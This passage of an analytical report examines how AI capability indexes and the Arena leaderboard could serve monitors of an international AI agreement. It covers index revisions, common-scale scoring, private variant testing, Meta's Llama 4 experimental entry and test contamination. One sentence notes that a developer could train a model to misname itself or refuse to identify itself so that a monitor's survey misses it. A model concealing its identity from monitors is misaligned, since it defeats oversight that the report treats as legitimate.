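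The change sharply lowered every leading model's score, although the models themselves were the same. VentureBeat reported that the top models had scored 73 on version 3 and scored 50 or below on version 4. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives a slightly higher figure of 51 for the new leader, GPT-5.2. Replacing a test on which a model scores 97% with one on which it scores 12% lowers its Index score by 8.5 points if the test carries a tenth of the weight.

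Artificial Analysis lists nine numbered versions of its index that took effect between January and November 2026, including four in September. It gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June, 60 a week later when it introduced version 4.1, and 62 by 1 September. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also gained two points each between The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below fable 5* and Artificial Analysis's 1 September figures. An August update probably caused these gains by replacing the models that marked three of the tests and revising another test.

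The highest Index score was 73 in December 2025, 65 in early June 2026 and 58 in late October 2026. AI progressed very fast over that year, but comparing these scores directly would suggest it got steadily worse. An agreement that set its limit at, say, 60 points would have become looser with almost every revision of the Index.

A monitor can't make scores from different versions comparable by adding a fixed correction for each version, because new tests affect models differently. In early September, Artificial Analysis reported the same score for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). After the move to version 5, the company's model pages listed GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 50, though part of that gap could come from effort settings, which may not be equivalent on the two pages. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight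 model also grew, from 3 points to 12.

The company chose the new CritPt questions partly by their difficulty for current models. From a revised set of 70 problems, it removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts and kept the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on those 40. If it also solved the 30 removed problems, it would score about 84% on the full set. Both figures are far above January's 11.6%, but the comparison isn't exact because the revised test also lets models run code.

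Keeping an old test going alongside the new one would help keep scores comparable for a while, but scores on the old test would soon cluster near 100%. Old models can be run on new tests, but a weak model may fail almost everything. The models used for grading also change. In 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace two of them because Google had withdrawn the versions it was using.

### Putting different tests on one scale

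Schools and examination boards need to compare pupils who sit different papers in different years, and a mark on a hard paper should count for more than the same mark on an easy one. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, does this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. A common-scale index applies the same idea to AI models and tests.

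Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a simple version. The team came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and from Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. They assumed that each model m has a single capability C, and that each test b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

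The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. A model whose capability is far below the test's difficulty scores close to zero, one far above it scores close to 100%, and one exactly at it has an expected score of 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises in between. Arena's formula has the same shape, but it compares a model with another model instead of with a test.

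A small invented example shows how this connects models that were never run on the same test. Every slope is 1, and the difficulty of test 1 is set to zero.

- Model X scores 88% on test 1 and 50% on test 2. The formula turns 88% into a lead of 2 over test 1, so X has a capability of 2. Since it gets half of test 2 right, that test has a difficulty of 2.
- Model Y scores 73% on test 2 and 27% on test 3. It is therefore 1 above test 2 and 1 below test 3, which gives Y a capability of 3 and test 3 a difficulty of 4.
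- Model Z scores 50% on test 3, so its capability is 4.

X and Z have no test in common, but Y shares tests with both, which is how Z can be placed two units ahead of X. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 98% on test 1, which it never took. Real results never fit the formula this exactly, so a computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones.

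Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 tests this way, using 1,324 scores, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on their scale, and the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year. When the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out a random group of tests each time, the yearly rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't seem to depend on a few particular tests.

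Another check was whether developers had inflated their results on the tests they like to advertise. Capabilities estimated from those tests were 0.12 units higher than those estimated from other tests, which is between two and three months of progress at the usual rate. This difference could easily be due to chance. However, the comparison averages over many models, so it could miss one developer that cheated a lot.

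The assumption that one number describes a model is false, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than predicted on a software test and worse on a test of recognising places from pictures, while Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. The single number still predicts most scores well, but it would understate the ability of a model that is excellent at one thing, such as breaking into computers, and mediocre at everything else. A party to an agreement might care a lot about such a model.

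### The indexes in use

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch defined it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point rise anywhere on the scale equals half the gap between those two models.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, the slope is 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, the slope is 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level sharply but is no help with much weaker or stronger ones, while WeirdML is less precise but useful over a wider range of models.

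Epoch now estimates a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best guess. The ranges are wide compared with the differences a monitor might want to measure. In Epoch's data to the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the width of that range equals more than five months of progress. A monitor might be unable to tell a developer several months ahead of an agreed schedule from one that was on time.

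Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, as Arena does, and its FAQ acknowledges that adding a model or test can slightly change existing scores. These changes seem small. When Epoch added older, less complete data for one analysis, the largest change in rank was from 97th to 102nd. A treaty would still have to specify which edition of the index counted, or someone else's release might put a party over a limit.

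To qualify, a model needs at least four test results that are neither close to zero nor close to 100%. Some results come from Epoch's own tests, some from independent leaderboards and some from developers' reports, which may include only favourable results. Epoch leaves out ratings from head-to-head votes because they don't fit on a scale from zero to one, so the ECI is independent of Arena. Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly address the concern about specialised models.

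Artificial Analysis launched its own common-scale index, the Progress Index, along with version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Its trends page describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's tests, and shows each model at its best effort setting. The Progress Index should have one advantage over the ECI, because a single company has run the tests under similar conditions. But it also relies entirely on that company's results, whereas Epoch draws on several sources. Either index is much better for following a developer over time than the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis redesigns to separate the newest models from one another.

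### Spotting a sudden acceleration

A steady scale lets a monitor check whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues tested this on invented data, because they couldn't have known the right answer with real data. They simulated years of model releases, made capabilities start rising faster at a chosen date, and generated noisy test scores. Their program then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint and raised an alarm if the later line was steep enough compared with the earlier one.

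With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months when all models sped up. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was raised from half the normal level to four times the normal level. Larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect, which is a problem because they leave less time to react. Three months at double speed bring six months of ordinary progress, compared with two years at eight times the speed.

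The program often raised false alarms. When the researchers simulated a steady trend with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If the pace really doubled in one year out of ten, fewer than one alarm in four would be real, even if the method never missed a doubling. Ho and colleagues call their detection method fairly ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, together with other evidence.

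They then tried it on real models. The best fit had a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This was the biggest change of pace in their data, but at a factor of 1.95 it fell just short of their twofold threshold, so it would not have triggered their alarm.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the ECI with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It found a break on 8 April 2024, when the best score's yearly rise nearly doubled, from 8.3 points to 15.5. It also found that the length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, began growing about 40% faster in 2024.

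The finding looks fairly solid, but the details are uncertain. The two lines are fitted to only 17 points, the models that set a new record during those four years. When Epoch resampled its data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line. Epoch didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve, which might fit as well as a sudden break. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than the ones it simulated.

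The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. But the first reasoning model in Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, a few weeks after the end of the estimated range for when the acceleration began. Either the estimated breakpoint is a little too early or something else had already sped up progress.

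The episode is a useful test case for an agreement because the acceleration was real but broke no rule. A monitor would have seen several developers improve faster than the old trend predicted and would have had to work out why. The index alone couldn't have shown whether the cause was a new training method or a hidden data centre. Detecting the acceleration would also have taken time. Epoch's analysis used 20 months of results from after the break, far more than the two or three months in the simulations.

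### Two rankings of Claude Fable 5.2

In July 2026, the same model led both test-based and vote-based rankings. Fable 5 was first on all six of Artificial Analysis's industry-specific indexes and on Arena's text, code and agent leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. By November, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when run at its highest effort setting, but only seventh on Arena's text leaderboard, level with the much older Claude Opus 4.6.

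Arena's visitors had almost no preference between Fable 5.2 and the older model, and a shortage of votes can't explain how close the scores were. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the true gap was probably less than ten points, and even with a ten-point lead, Fable 5.2 would win only about 51 of 100 battles against the older model.

The two rankings measure different kinds of work. Three quarters of the Intelligence Index now consists of business projects, programming and science, and many of these tasks take a model hundreds of steps. Ordinary chat prompts are often too easy to show an advantage on such work. Fable 5.2's first places on Arena's web development and agent leaderboards fit this explanation, because people there judged finished work instead of a chat answer and agreed with the tests.

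Anthropic may instead have tuned the model for the tests. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that once everyone watches a test, scores on it can rise without a matching rise in general ability, and that the only remedy he knew was to make new tests. Tuning seems an unlikely explanation here, because most of the Index is based on material that developers shouldn't have, and Arena's visitors reached the same verdict about web pages and agents without using any of those tests.

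The Intelligence Index is therefore probably the better guide to how far Fable 5.2 had advanced, at least in the technical work most relevant to an AI agreement. A government that wanted to play down the model's progress could still point to a large public vote in which Fable 5.2 tied with a model nine months older. To prevent that argument, the parties would have to agree on which tasks count before either had a model to defend.

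## Testing private versions and publishing only the best

Even if the parties agreed on which tasks count, each developer could choose which version of its model to test. Shortly before a launch, a developer usually has several candidates that share the same base training but differ in the final stages of training. On Arena, it can enter them all under code names, learn privately how each one scores, and publish only the best score. The published score then depends partly on how many versions the developer tried, and outsiders don't know that number.

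*The Leaderboard Illusion* drew wide attention to this practice in April 2025. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they acknowledged their interest in the result. Arena published a reply disputing most of the main findings. Together, the two sides released enough numbers to settle several of the disputes.

### Counting the hidden models

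In November 2024, Cohere asked Arena why one of its models was appearing in fewer battles than its rivals' models. In the discussions that followed, it learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. Cohere's researchers and their university colleagues then audited 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025.

Arena leaves private variants out of the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them by running a program on Arena itself. From January to March 2025, the program collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It prompted the models to identify themselves and their developers, and many gave answers like "Llama, trained by Meta". Arena's filter for revealed identities should have discarded these votes, and the program voted only for ties as a further precaution.

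*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the lead-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten variants and Amazon seven, while several smaller companies had one each. Meta then released one model publicly, and it entered the ranking in second place, according to the paper's NeurIPS abstract.

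These counts rely on models identifying themselves correctly, which they don't always do. Some of Arena's own experimental systems claimed to be ChatGPT, and the researchers couldn't identify another 14 code-named models. The evidence for most of Meta's variants is fairly strong. One, code-named kronus, named Meta or its Llama models 73 times, although a few others answered only once or twice. The timing is less exact, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* places all 27 variants in March 2025 but its tables show two of them in battles in February.

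Arena denied having an unstated policy that favoured certain companies. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, when Arena was still a project of the research group LMSYS. The rules that LMSYS (2024) published did allow a developer to enter a model anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw the model. But they apparently didn't say that a developer could test several variants, since Arena also promised in its reply that a future version would explicitly allow this. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included a sentence allowing it.

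It is harder to tell whether Arena favoured large companies. Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, if Arena had the capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's researchers said they had submitted private variants only to study the practice and had never done so before. Even so, Arena tested Cohere's models when asked, which counts against there being a closed group of favoured companies. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, but they couldn't tell from their data whether those labs were unaware of the option or had nothing to test.

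### Why the best of many tries scores too high

Suppose a developer enters N variants whose measured scores follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. Let F(x) be the chance that any one variant scores below x. The best variant scores below x only if all N do, which has probability F(x)^N.

With ten variants, this probability is one half when F(x) is 0.933, because 0.933^10 is about 0.5. On a normal curve, 93.3% of values lie below the point 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average, so the best of ten variants has an even chance of scoring at least that high. With 27 variants, F(x) must be about 0.975, which raises the point to 1.95 standard deviations. These figures are the best variant's median leads over the average. Its average lead is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard deviations with ten variants and 2.00 with 27.

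The bias doesn't depend on the bell shape. For any distribution, the average score of the best variant exceeds that of a single entry by

gain = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

With at least two variants, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the gain is positive whenever scores vary. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses this fact to prove that selective disclosure violates the assumption that each Arena score is an unbiased estimate of a model's strength.

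To convert standard deviations into Arena points, it is necessary to know why the variants' scores differ. Part of the difference is luck in the votes, which has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points for evenly matched models with n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The rest comes from real differences, because voters like some variants better than others. The two kinds of variation combine as follows:

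gain = c × √(σ_real² + σ_luck²)

Here c is the best variant's average lead in standard deviations, and σ_real and σ_luck are the standard deviations of the real differences and of luck. On average, σ_real²/(σ_real² + σ_luck²) of the gain is real.

The table applies these formulas to variants with 3,000 votes each. The last two columns assume that real differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value the researchers use as an example.

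| Variants tested | Best variant's average lead, in standard deviations | Gain in points if all variants are identical | Gain in points if variants really differ | Part of that gain that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

The lucky part of the gain fades as people vote on the released model, because new votes are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. How quickly it fades depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If it does, a model with 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after still has 60% of its lucky gain. Reducing that to 10% would take a total of 27,000 votes after release. If Arena counted only the new votes, the lucky gain would disappear at once. The real part of the gain stays either way, as long as visitors' tastes and prompts don't change much.

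### Is the gain 100 points or 11?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena replied that the effect was only about 11 points, even after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

The two sides had simulated different things. The researchers drew each variant's true strength at random from a normal curve centred on 1200. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, correctly objected that the result depended entirely on the curve's width. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, so about one variant in six would beat its family's average by more than 65 points, well above the 39 points that separated first place from 22nd in November 2026.

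The researchers revised their paper in May 2025, adding an appendix that gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants. That gain implies a more believable standard deviation of 27 points, but they left the 100-point figure in the main text.

Arena's simulation started from real votes but assumed that all 50 variants were identical, so only luck could separate their scores. Its result was 11 points, close to the table's 14 for that case. The researchers' appendix gives 18 because it uses an approximation that is somewhat too high for these numbers of variants. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the effect of luck, which can't produce a gap anywhere near 100 points once each variant has a few thousand votes.

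The researchers and Arena still disagree about variants that really differ. The researchers replied that developers test variants with different training data, settings and random starting points, not 50 copies of the same model. They also said that the advantage of picking the variant voters like best doesn't fade. Arena agrees that this advantage lasts but doesn't consider it a bias, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

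That position is reasonable if the ranking is meant to help people choose a chatbot, but it is less reassuring for someone monitoring an agreement. The candidates come from the same base training and are often about equally good overall, with one slightly better at mathematics and another at conversation. By choosing the one that Arena's visitors prefer, the developer might gain 38 points without making any of them more capable.

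The size of this lasting gain depends on how much a real developer's variants differ, and neither side has published a good estimate. The researchers did run a small experiment on the live site in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

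Arena complained that the researchers had left out the margins of error. It gave the scores as 1069 ±27 and 1054, with a margin of about 20. That puts the margin on the difference at about 34 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 15 or 17. Arena is right that the experiment doesn't show a fault in its scoring. But the researchers entered identical models so that chance would be the only explanation for a gap, and a developer that published the luckier copy would still have finished several places higher.

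The second test used two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. This is closer to what a developer would do, but it is only one pair, and the researchers chose to show the extremes of the scores. They didn't publish the margins of error for this pair, and if those were as wide as for the smaller model, luck could explain most of the 38-point gap. The experiment shows that the choice of version can matter, but it is weak evidence of how much a developer with 27 variants would gain.

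### More battles, more data

Private variants also give a developer more data, because a company that runs its own models can record every prompt Arena sends them. A company whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving that model. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Developers also received very different amounts of exposure. On 31 January 2025, a Google variant code-named enigma appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers collected, or 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached the same share on 28 February. The highest share for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. These figures overstate the usual gap because each is a company's highest daily share, based on a sample of only 100 to 200 battles.

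The researchers estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of Arena's data over the whole period and OpenAI's received 20.4%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7%. Arena didn't deny the imbalance. It said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often had several of the best models.

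Arena did object to another figure, the researchers' 8.8% share for open-source models, and said the true share for open models was 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about the definition of "open". The 8.8% covers 41 models with fully open licences. The researchers counted models such as Llama and Gemma separately because those models' licences restrict how people may use them. Adding the two groups gives 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

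Having more data helps a developer because people keep asking Arena's models the same things, so a large sample of past prompts gives a rough preview of future ones. The researchers examined 197,217 one-question chats that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. About a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January.

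To estimate how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model by the same amount, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7%, and the 70% version won 49.9%.

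Training on Arena data made the model much better at Arena-style questions but not more knowledgeable. If anything, it did slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

Arena objected, fairly, that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the experiment didn't show that anyone could double a model's performance with Arena's human voters. The researchers defend the test by citing the 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's rankings. But that figure describes models trained in the ordinary way, and the correlation could be weaker for a model trained on the same kind of prompts that the test contains. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can raise a score without raising general ability, but weak evidence of how many Arena points it would add.

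### Models that stop being compared

Arena also has to retire old models to make room for new ones. In spring 2025 its public code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models were receiving almost no battles, and Arena had not announced this for most of them. Open-weight models were slightly more likely to have dropped out, at about 88% compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

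Retiring models from a leaderboard can distort the ranking because the questions people ask change over time. The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. In one run, all four models kept competing as the second task became more common. In the other, D retired halfway through, before it could benefit from the change. The two runs produced completely different final rankings.

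A second simulation involved a more extreme problem. If no chain of battles connects two groups of models, the votes contain no information about how the groups compare. In the simulation, a sparse record of this kind produced wrong rankings, but the researchers did not show that Arena's real record had ever split this way.

Retired models would be a problem for an agreement that defined its limit relative to an old model, for example by forbidding any model that scored more than 100 points above the best model of 2026. If Arena stopped showing the old model to visitors, the old model's score would be based on questions from 2026, while newer models' scores would be based on questions from later years. The monitor would need Arena to keep a few old models in regular use.

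### What Arena changed

The researchers recommended five changes. The table compares them with Arena's policy as it stood in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant and forbid withdrawals | Not adopted: developers receive results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
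| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena's main response was a warning label. In its reply to the study, it promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The label it introduced on 18 September 2025 instead applies to any model that the developer first tested anonymously. It marks the model's score as "preliminary" until the model has received "enough fresh votes" after its release. Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough, and the label doesn't show how many variants the developer tested.

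The label also doesn't mean that Arena will discard the earlier votes, although it can. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. If Arena did this for every new model, it would remove the part of the gain from selective disclosure that is due to luck, but the margins of error would be wider in the first few weeks.

Other rules make it harder to test one model and release another. A developer may launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere, but it must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest the model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop at the developer's request. A developer can still hide a bad result, but only before the model becomes public.

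Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 allowed the developer of a public model to choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the visitor's question. A developer could have used these instructions to adjust a model's style without training it. By October, the policy no longer included this permission.

Private testing was common before these changes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models. Arena hasn't said how those tests were divided among developers.

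### Reading a jump in rank

Under the table's assumptions, a developer that previously tested only one variant could raise its score by 40 points by testing 27 and publishing only the best. A monitor might mistake that gain for the result of better training or more compute. Forty points is about the size of the November 2026 gap between Google and the best Chinese model. There is no evidence that private testing caused that gap, but the score alone can't rule it out.

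Private testing is especially likely to distort comparisons between countries, because developers may use it to very different extents. In early 2025 the researchers found only one private variant each from the Chinese companies Alibaba and StepFun, far fewer than from Meta or Google. If American companies routinely publish the best of many variants and Chinese companies the best of a few, Arena would show an American lead even if the models were equally good. A government that used the ranking to measure its lead would overestimate it.

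Following a single developer over time is safer, provided its testing habits don't change. A company that always publishes the best of about 30 variants gets roughly the same boost each time, so the boost cancels out when a monitor compares its successive models. Modest changes in the number of variants matter little, since going from 27 to 50 adds only about five points. The comparison misleads when a developer goes from testing one or two variants to testing dozens, a change outsiders can't see in the published scores.

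Very rapid changes at the top of a leaderboard are a warning sign of private testing. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and Google regained the lead a day later with another version. A week is too short to train a new frontier model. The researchers concluded that Google had probably been testing several versions at once, although it may instead have had the second one ready and held it back. Either way, the change of leader shows very little about the pace of training.

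A monitor could count private variants by repeating the researchers' survey, since any government could easily run 150 battles a day. The survey would work less well against a developer that wanted to hide its variants, because any developer could train a model to name a rival or to refuse every time to identify itself. One of Amazon's variants already refused in most of its answers. Arena has the complete record, including the scores of variants that developers withdrew, so if an agreement relied on Arena's ranking, its monitors would probably need access to that record.

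Private testing may even give a monitor some advance notice. The researchers encountered one of Meta's variants on 17 February 2025, more than six weeks before Meta released Llama 4. A party that watched for strong code-named models could learn about a new system while its developer was still deciding which version to publish.

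## Submitting models tuned for the test

Choosing the best of many variants can raise a score only as far as the variants differ. A developer can gain more by training a variant for the leaderboard. Meta did this with Llama 4 Maverick in the spring of 2025, around the time it was testing 27 private variants on Arena. It then released a different model to the public under almost the same name.

### The two Mavericks

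Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on Arena, but people couldn't download it.

Arena's users began asking questions, and by 8 April Arena had issued a statement, which Willison quoted. Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a custom model optimised for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to test the downloadable version and update its policies.

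The battles showed that voters had liked the experimental version's answers, which were consistently long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). By 11 April the downloadable version was on the leaderboard too, in 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that most of the models ahead of it had been around for some time.

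Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid custom versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta hadn't told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that Meta's figures were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different tests to get higher scores. If so, the problem went beyond Arena, and perhaps no single version of Maverick could have achieved all the advertised scores. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had little reason to protect the Llama team, but his account fits what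 Arena found. Switching models between tests is different, though, from training a model on the test answers.

Arena later required the tested and released versions of a model to be identical, but a developer can still tune the version it releases for the test. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick to everyone, its score would have been legitimate but just as poor a guide to what the model could do.

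A monitor who trusted the ranking on 5 April would have thought that Meta had almost caught up with the leader. Arena corrected this error within a week, but it was easy to detect. Anyone could download and test the released model, and the ranked version had "Experimental" in its name, a label that a developer trying to mislead inspectors could leave out.

### Training for the voters' taste

Developers tune a model for Arena with the same method they use to make any chatbot pleasant to talk to. They collect pairs of answers, record which one people preferred, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

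P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is Arena's formula in different units, applied to answers instead of models. If the reward model predicted Arena's votes perfectly, one unit of r would equal about 174 Arena points.

The chatbot then writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes answers like the high-reward ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot's behaviour moves too far from the original. If the penalty is weak, the chatbot can learn to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly, such as longer answers or more emoticons.

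Training a model on Arena's prompts and votes is not dishonest. A company that trains on its customers' preferences improves its product by their standards, and a model trained on Arena's data may please other people too. But the model's score can rise much more than its ability. Meta's conduct was worse than ordinary tuning because the company advertised the score of a model that its users didn't get.

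### Test questions that leak into training

An emoticon won't help a model on a physics problem, but having seen the answer will. Suppose a model could solve a fraction p of a test's questions unaided, and has memorised the answers to a fraction s of them, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its expected score is

score = p + s(1 − p)

A model that could solve 40% of a test's questions unaided, and has memorised a random quarter of the answers, scores 55%, a gain of 15 points. On an easier test where it could solve 90%, the same amount of memorising adds only 2.5 points. Leaked answers therefore most distort the scores on hard tests, which are the best at separating frontier models.

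Test questions can leak into a model's training data, which is known as contamination. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and people post test questions in papers, code repositories and forums. Filters can remove pages that repeat a known question word for word, but a translation or paraphrase may get through. A developer can also cheat by training on the questions or on thousands of close copies. Some practices are harder to classify, such as paying experts to write practice problems in the style of a popular test. A model trained on those problems does learn something, though perhaps not much that is useful outside that style.

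Agents may also look up the answers while working. FrontierCode uses real open-source projects whose solutions might be online, so its software scans each attempt and scores it zero if the model looked up the solution.

Deliberate and accidental leaks raise a score in the same way. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the developer's training data, internal messages or a witness. It is easier to find out whether there was a leak. A tester can write new questions of the same difficulty and see which models do worse on them than on the original ones.

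Artificial Analysis came close to doing this in October 2026 when it revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It removed the 600 questions it had published and some that had become too easy, and added new ones. On a scale from −100 to 100, models lost 2 points on average, but the median change was only 0.6, so some models must have lost much more than most. Those models may have learned the published questions or got more of their score from the easy ones. Artificial Analysis has since published a new sample of questions, chosen to match the private set in difficulty. If a future model does much better on the sample than on the private questions, the sample has probably leaked into its training data.

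### From 3 points to 12

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private tests and held-out answers in its Intelligence Index from 20% to 40%, partly to prevent gaming. It then raised the weight to 45% in version 4.3 and to 60% in version 5, in October. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5.

The gap grew because the test changed, not because a stronger model came out. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's model scored 55 on version 4.3.2, and it scored 46 on version 5 a few days later. The 3-point gap on the old version implies that the leader scored about 58 there, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new one. The gap therefore seems to have grown entirely because Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell.

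Even the figure of 12 depends on counting the model as open-weight before its weights were available. Moonshot didn't post them until 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The best models that people could already download in late October scored 32, which put them 26 points behind.

The scores on individual tests only partly support the conclusion that open-weight developers had trained on public tests and that this showed on private questions. The table gives each test's contribution to the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the difference in their scores multiplied by the test's weight. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

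| Test | Questions | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Other five tests together | Mixed | 50% | – | – | about 0.5 |

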